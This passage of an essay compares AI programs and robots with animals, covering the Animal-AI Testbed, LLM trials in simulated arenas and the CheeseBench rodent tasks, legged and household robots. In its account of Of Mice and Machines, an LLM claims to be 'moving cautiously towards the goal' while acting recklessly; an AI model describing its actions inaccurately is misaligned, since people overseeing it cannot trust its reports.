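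At still smaller sizes, engineers copy the wings too, because ordinary motors and propellers become inefficient. In 2019 a Harvard team flew a flapping-wing robot that weighed about a quarter of a gram and carried its own solar cells. It needed lamps brighter than sunlight and stayed up for less than a second. A fruit fly weighs much less and can fly for hours.

How much engineers gain from copying an animal depends on the limits they work under. If human-level AI had to run on as little energy as a fly uses, the case for studying flies first would be much stronger.

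### Animal psychology for programs

Flying is only part of what animals can do. Crosby, Beyret and colleagues adapted experiments from animal psychology to test programs for other abilities, such as remembering where food went, in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (2020). A program sees through a camera on a ball in a simulated arena, and can turn the ball or move it forwards or backwards. It gains points by touching green or yellow balls, which stand for food, and fails if it touches a red one.

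In the 2019 competition, developers could train their programs in the arena with the kinds of object used in the 900 tests, but they did not see the tests themselves. Most of the 60 teams used reinforcement learning. The organisers also wrote a very simple program that steered towards the colour of food and away from the colour of danger.

| Test | What the program must do | Simple program | Best 2019 entrant |
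|---|---|---|---|
| Y-maze | Choose between two visible options | 72.5% | 88.4% |
| Radial maze | Collect food from several arms | 7.4% | 51.9% |
| Detour | Go around a barrier to reach food | 0% | 31.1% |
| Object permanence | Find food that has moved out of sight | 0% | 25.6% |
| Tool use | Use one object to get at another | 0.8% | 9.5% |

A simple program can succeed in Y-mazes, which shows that machines can pass some animal tests without much intelligence. Object permanence is harder to fake, and chicks a few days old show signs of it.

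Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, gave 40 of the tests to 52 children aged 6 to 10 and compared their results with those of 30 of the 2019 entrants. The children earned 61 per cent of the available points on average. The programs averaged 34 per cent, and the best of them earned 49 per cent. The programs kept up with the children on simple food-finding and choices but fell behind elsewhere. Even changing the colour of the walls and floor made them worse at reaching food they could otherwise reach. Both groups did badly at tool use. The children had twice as long for each test, to allow for slower reactions, but it is hard to see how this would explain why the colour changes hurt the programs' performance.

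Training on the tests themselves has not solved the problem. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, trained Dreamer-v3 on a third of the 900 tests, including one version of every task. This reinforcement learning program had done very well in the video game *Minecraft*, but it would have placed 25th in the 2019 competition, two places above a program with a few hand-written rules. The winner had trained for nearly three times as many steps, so Dreamer-v3 might improve with more training.

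### Language models in the arena and the maze

*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested three LLMs in the same arena: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model received a picture of the view from the ball and replied with commands such as "turn 90 degrees" or "go forward 10 units". Once the ball had carried them out, the model received another picture.

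The models managed some of the easiest tests but scored close to zero on most of the later levels. Children did better throughout, and in the main experiment no LLM beat the average of the ten best 2019 entrants at any level. The low scores were partly due to the controls. A model that rotated 180 degrees saw nothing while rotating, so it could miss food that was 90 degrees to its right. It also had at most 30 turns per test, whereas the children could adjust their course continuously. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn that badly chosen tests can make an AI look more or less capable than it is, and this one probably made the LLMs look less capable.

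*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 13 LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, on nine experiments that psychologists use with rats and mice. The models received each experiment as a map made of text characters. They were told to maximise their reward but not how to earn it, and they could save short notes for themselves. Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7 per cent of trials, compared with 38 per cent for random moves and an estimated 78.9 per cent for rodents. It also solved every trial of a maze that requires remembering which arms it has already visited.

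Three problems make it hard to conclude from Bugaud's comparison that Opus 4.7 is smarter than a rat. He estimated the rodent scores from published experiments that used different procedures and measures. In his version of the water maze, a platform that should be hidden appears on the map as a symbol. The models' training data also probably includes many descriptions of these experiments.

The scoring also favours the models. Each leading model tried every experiment in three visual formats, usually ten times in each, and Bugaud counted only its best format. A model with a true success rate of 50 per cent in all three formats would average about 63 per cent on this measure. He reports that using only the standard format lowers scores by roughly 5 to 15 points. That would put Opus 4.7 between about 72 and 82 per cent, too close to the rodent estimate to tell which is higher.

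One experiment had the opposite result. A signal warns the animal of a shock, and it has to move to the other side of the box in time. Most of the leading models managed this in only 10 to 40 per cent of trials, while a smaller model managed 95 per cent and a basic trial-and-error program that failed in all the spatial mazes managed 100. Bugaud suspects that the leading models waited too long before acting. The results don't fit the idea that a system masters simple animal skills before complex ones.

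AI agents also handled danger poorly in *Of Mice and Machines* (2025), which compares them with mice at reaching a goal while a predator is about. Both the reinforcement learning agents and an LLM behaved recklessly. The LLM wrote that it was "moving cautiously towards the goal" but entered without any apparent strategy. It reacted when it saw the predator, but was less careful and flexible than the mice. Mice may care more about the predator than the agents had reason to, because a mouse has only one life and descends from mice that avoided being eaten.

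### Legs, hands and housework

Legged robots have made good progress. In 2022 a four-legged robot from ETH Zurich hiked a trail in the Alps in slightly less time than is suggested for human walkers. It had learned to walk in simulation, just as the racing drones had learned to fly.

Hands are harder, because a grip depends on friction and on how an object bends or slips, which simulators reproduce less accurately. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. It finished about 60 per cent of scrambles that took 15 turns to undo, but only 20 per cent of the hardest, which took 26. A separate program worked out the moves, so the failures came from handling the cube.

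Housework combines these skills in rooms the robot has never seen. When 1X began taking orders for its household robot Neo in October 2025, it planned to have staff operate the robot remotely for chores it had not learned. A video of a robot loading a dishwasher is weak evidence of its abilities unless viewers know whether a person was controlling it, how many attempts it took, and whether the developers had trained it in that kitchen.

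These results set a lower limit on what robots could do by 2026, and the best current machines may do more. A convincing test of household robots would resemble the Abu Dhabi race, with outsiders choosing the homes and chores and counting the failures. No robot appears to have shown in such a test that it can run an unfamiliar household as reliably as a person.

### Intelligence, bodies or data

Having a person operate a robot by remote control can show whether its body is the problem. If the person can do a chore through the robot's cameras and grippers, the body is good enough for that chore, and the problem is how the robot controls it. If the person fails too, the robot may need better fingers or a sense of touch. A lack of good fingers would do little to support the claim that AI must match a worm or a fly before it can surpass humans, since a person who loses the use of their hands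 does not become less intelligent.

Training data probably explains a good deal of the gap. The Delft team could generate as much practice as it liked in a simulator that predicted real lap times well, though not crashes. Nobody has an equally good simulator for handling wet laundry, and the internet contains far more descriptions of folding a shirt than records of the forces involved. If data is the main obstacle, robots will improve as companies collect more of it, but they may well reach animal-level skill only after machines surpass people at most work done on a computer.

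The prerequisite claim is strongest if machines lack intelligence itself. Zador and colleagues describe a self-driving car that treats an empty plastic bag on the road as a serious obstacle because it doesn't understand what a bag is. The programs that struggled when the arena's walls changed colour seem to have a similar problem. If machines cannot apply what they have learned to slightly different situations, they should do worse in science and business as well as in kitchens, and LeCun would have a reason to want cat-level AI first.

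The evidence for this explanation is strongest for older programs that learned in narrow environments. Bugaud's results suggest that newer LLMs can often work out an unfamiliar task from rewards when they receive it as text. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 arena study with the newest models and finer controls. If those models still lost track of food behind a wall, the case for missing intelligence would be stronger, because the controls would be a less likely cause.
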